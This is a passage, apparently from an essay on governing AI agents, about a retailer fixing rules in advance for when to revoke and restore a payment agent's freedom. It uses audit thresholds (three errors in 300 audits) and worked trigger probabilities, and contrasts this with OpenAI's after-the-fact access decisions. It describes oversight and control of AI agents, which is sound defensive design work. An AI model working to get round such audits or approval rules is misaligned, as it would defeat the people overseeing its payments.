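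The retailer can decide in advance when to withdraw the agent's freedom and when to restore it, whereas OpenAI had to make those decisions about access after the trouble had begun. After a single large loss, or a near miss that could have caused one, the retailer might immediately require approval for every payment of that type. For small errors, it might do so after three in any planned set of 300 audits. If auditors recognise every error, an agent with an error rate of 0.2% would trigger this rule in about 2% of sets, and one with an error rate of 2% would trigger it in about 94%. To regain its freedom, the agent would need a good record collected after the fix.
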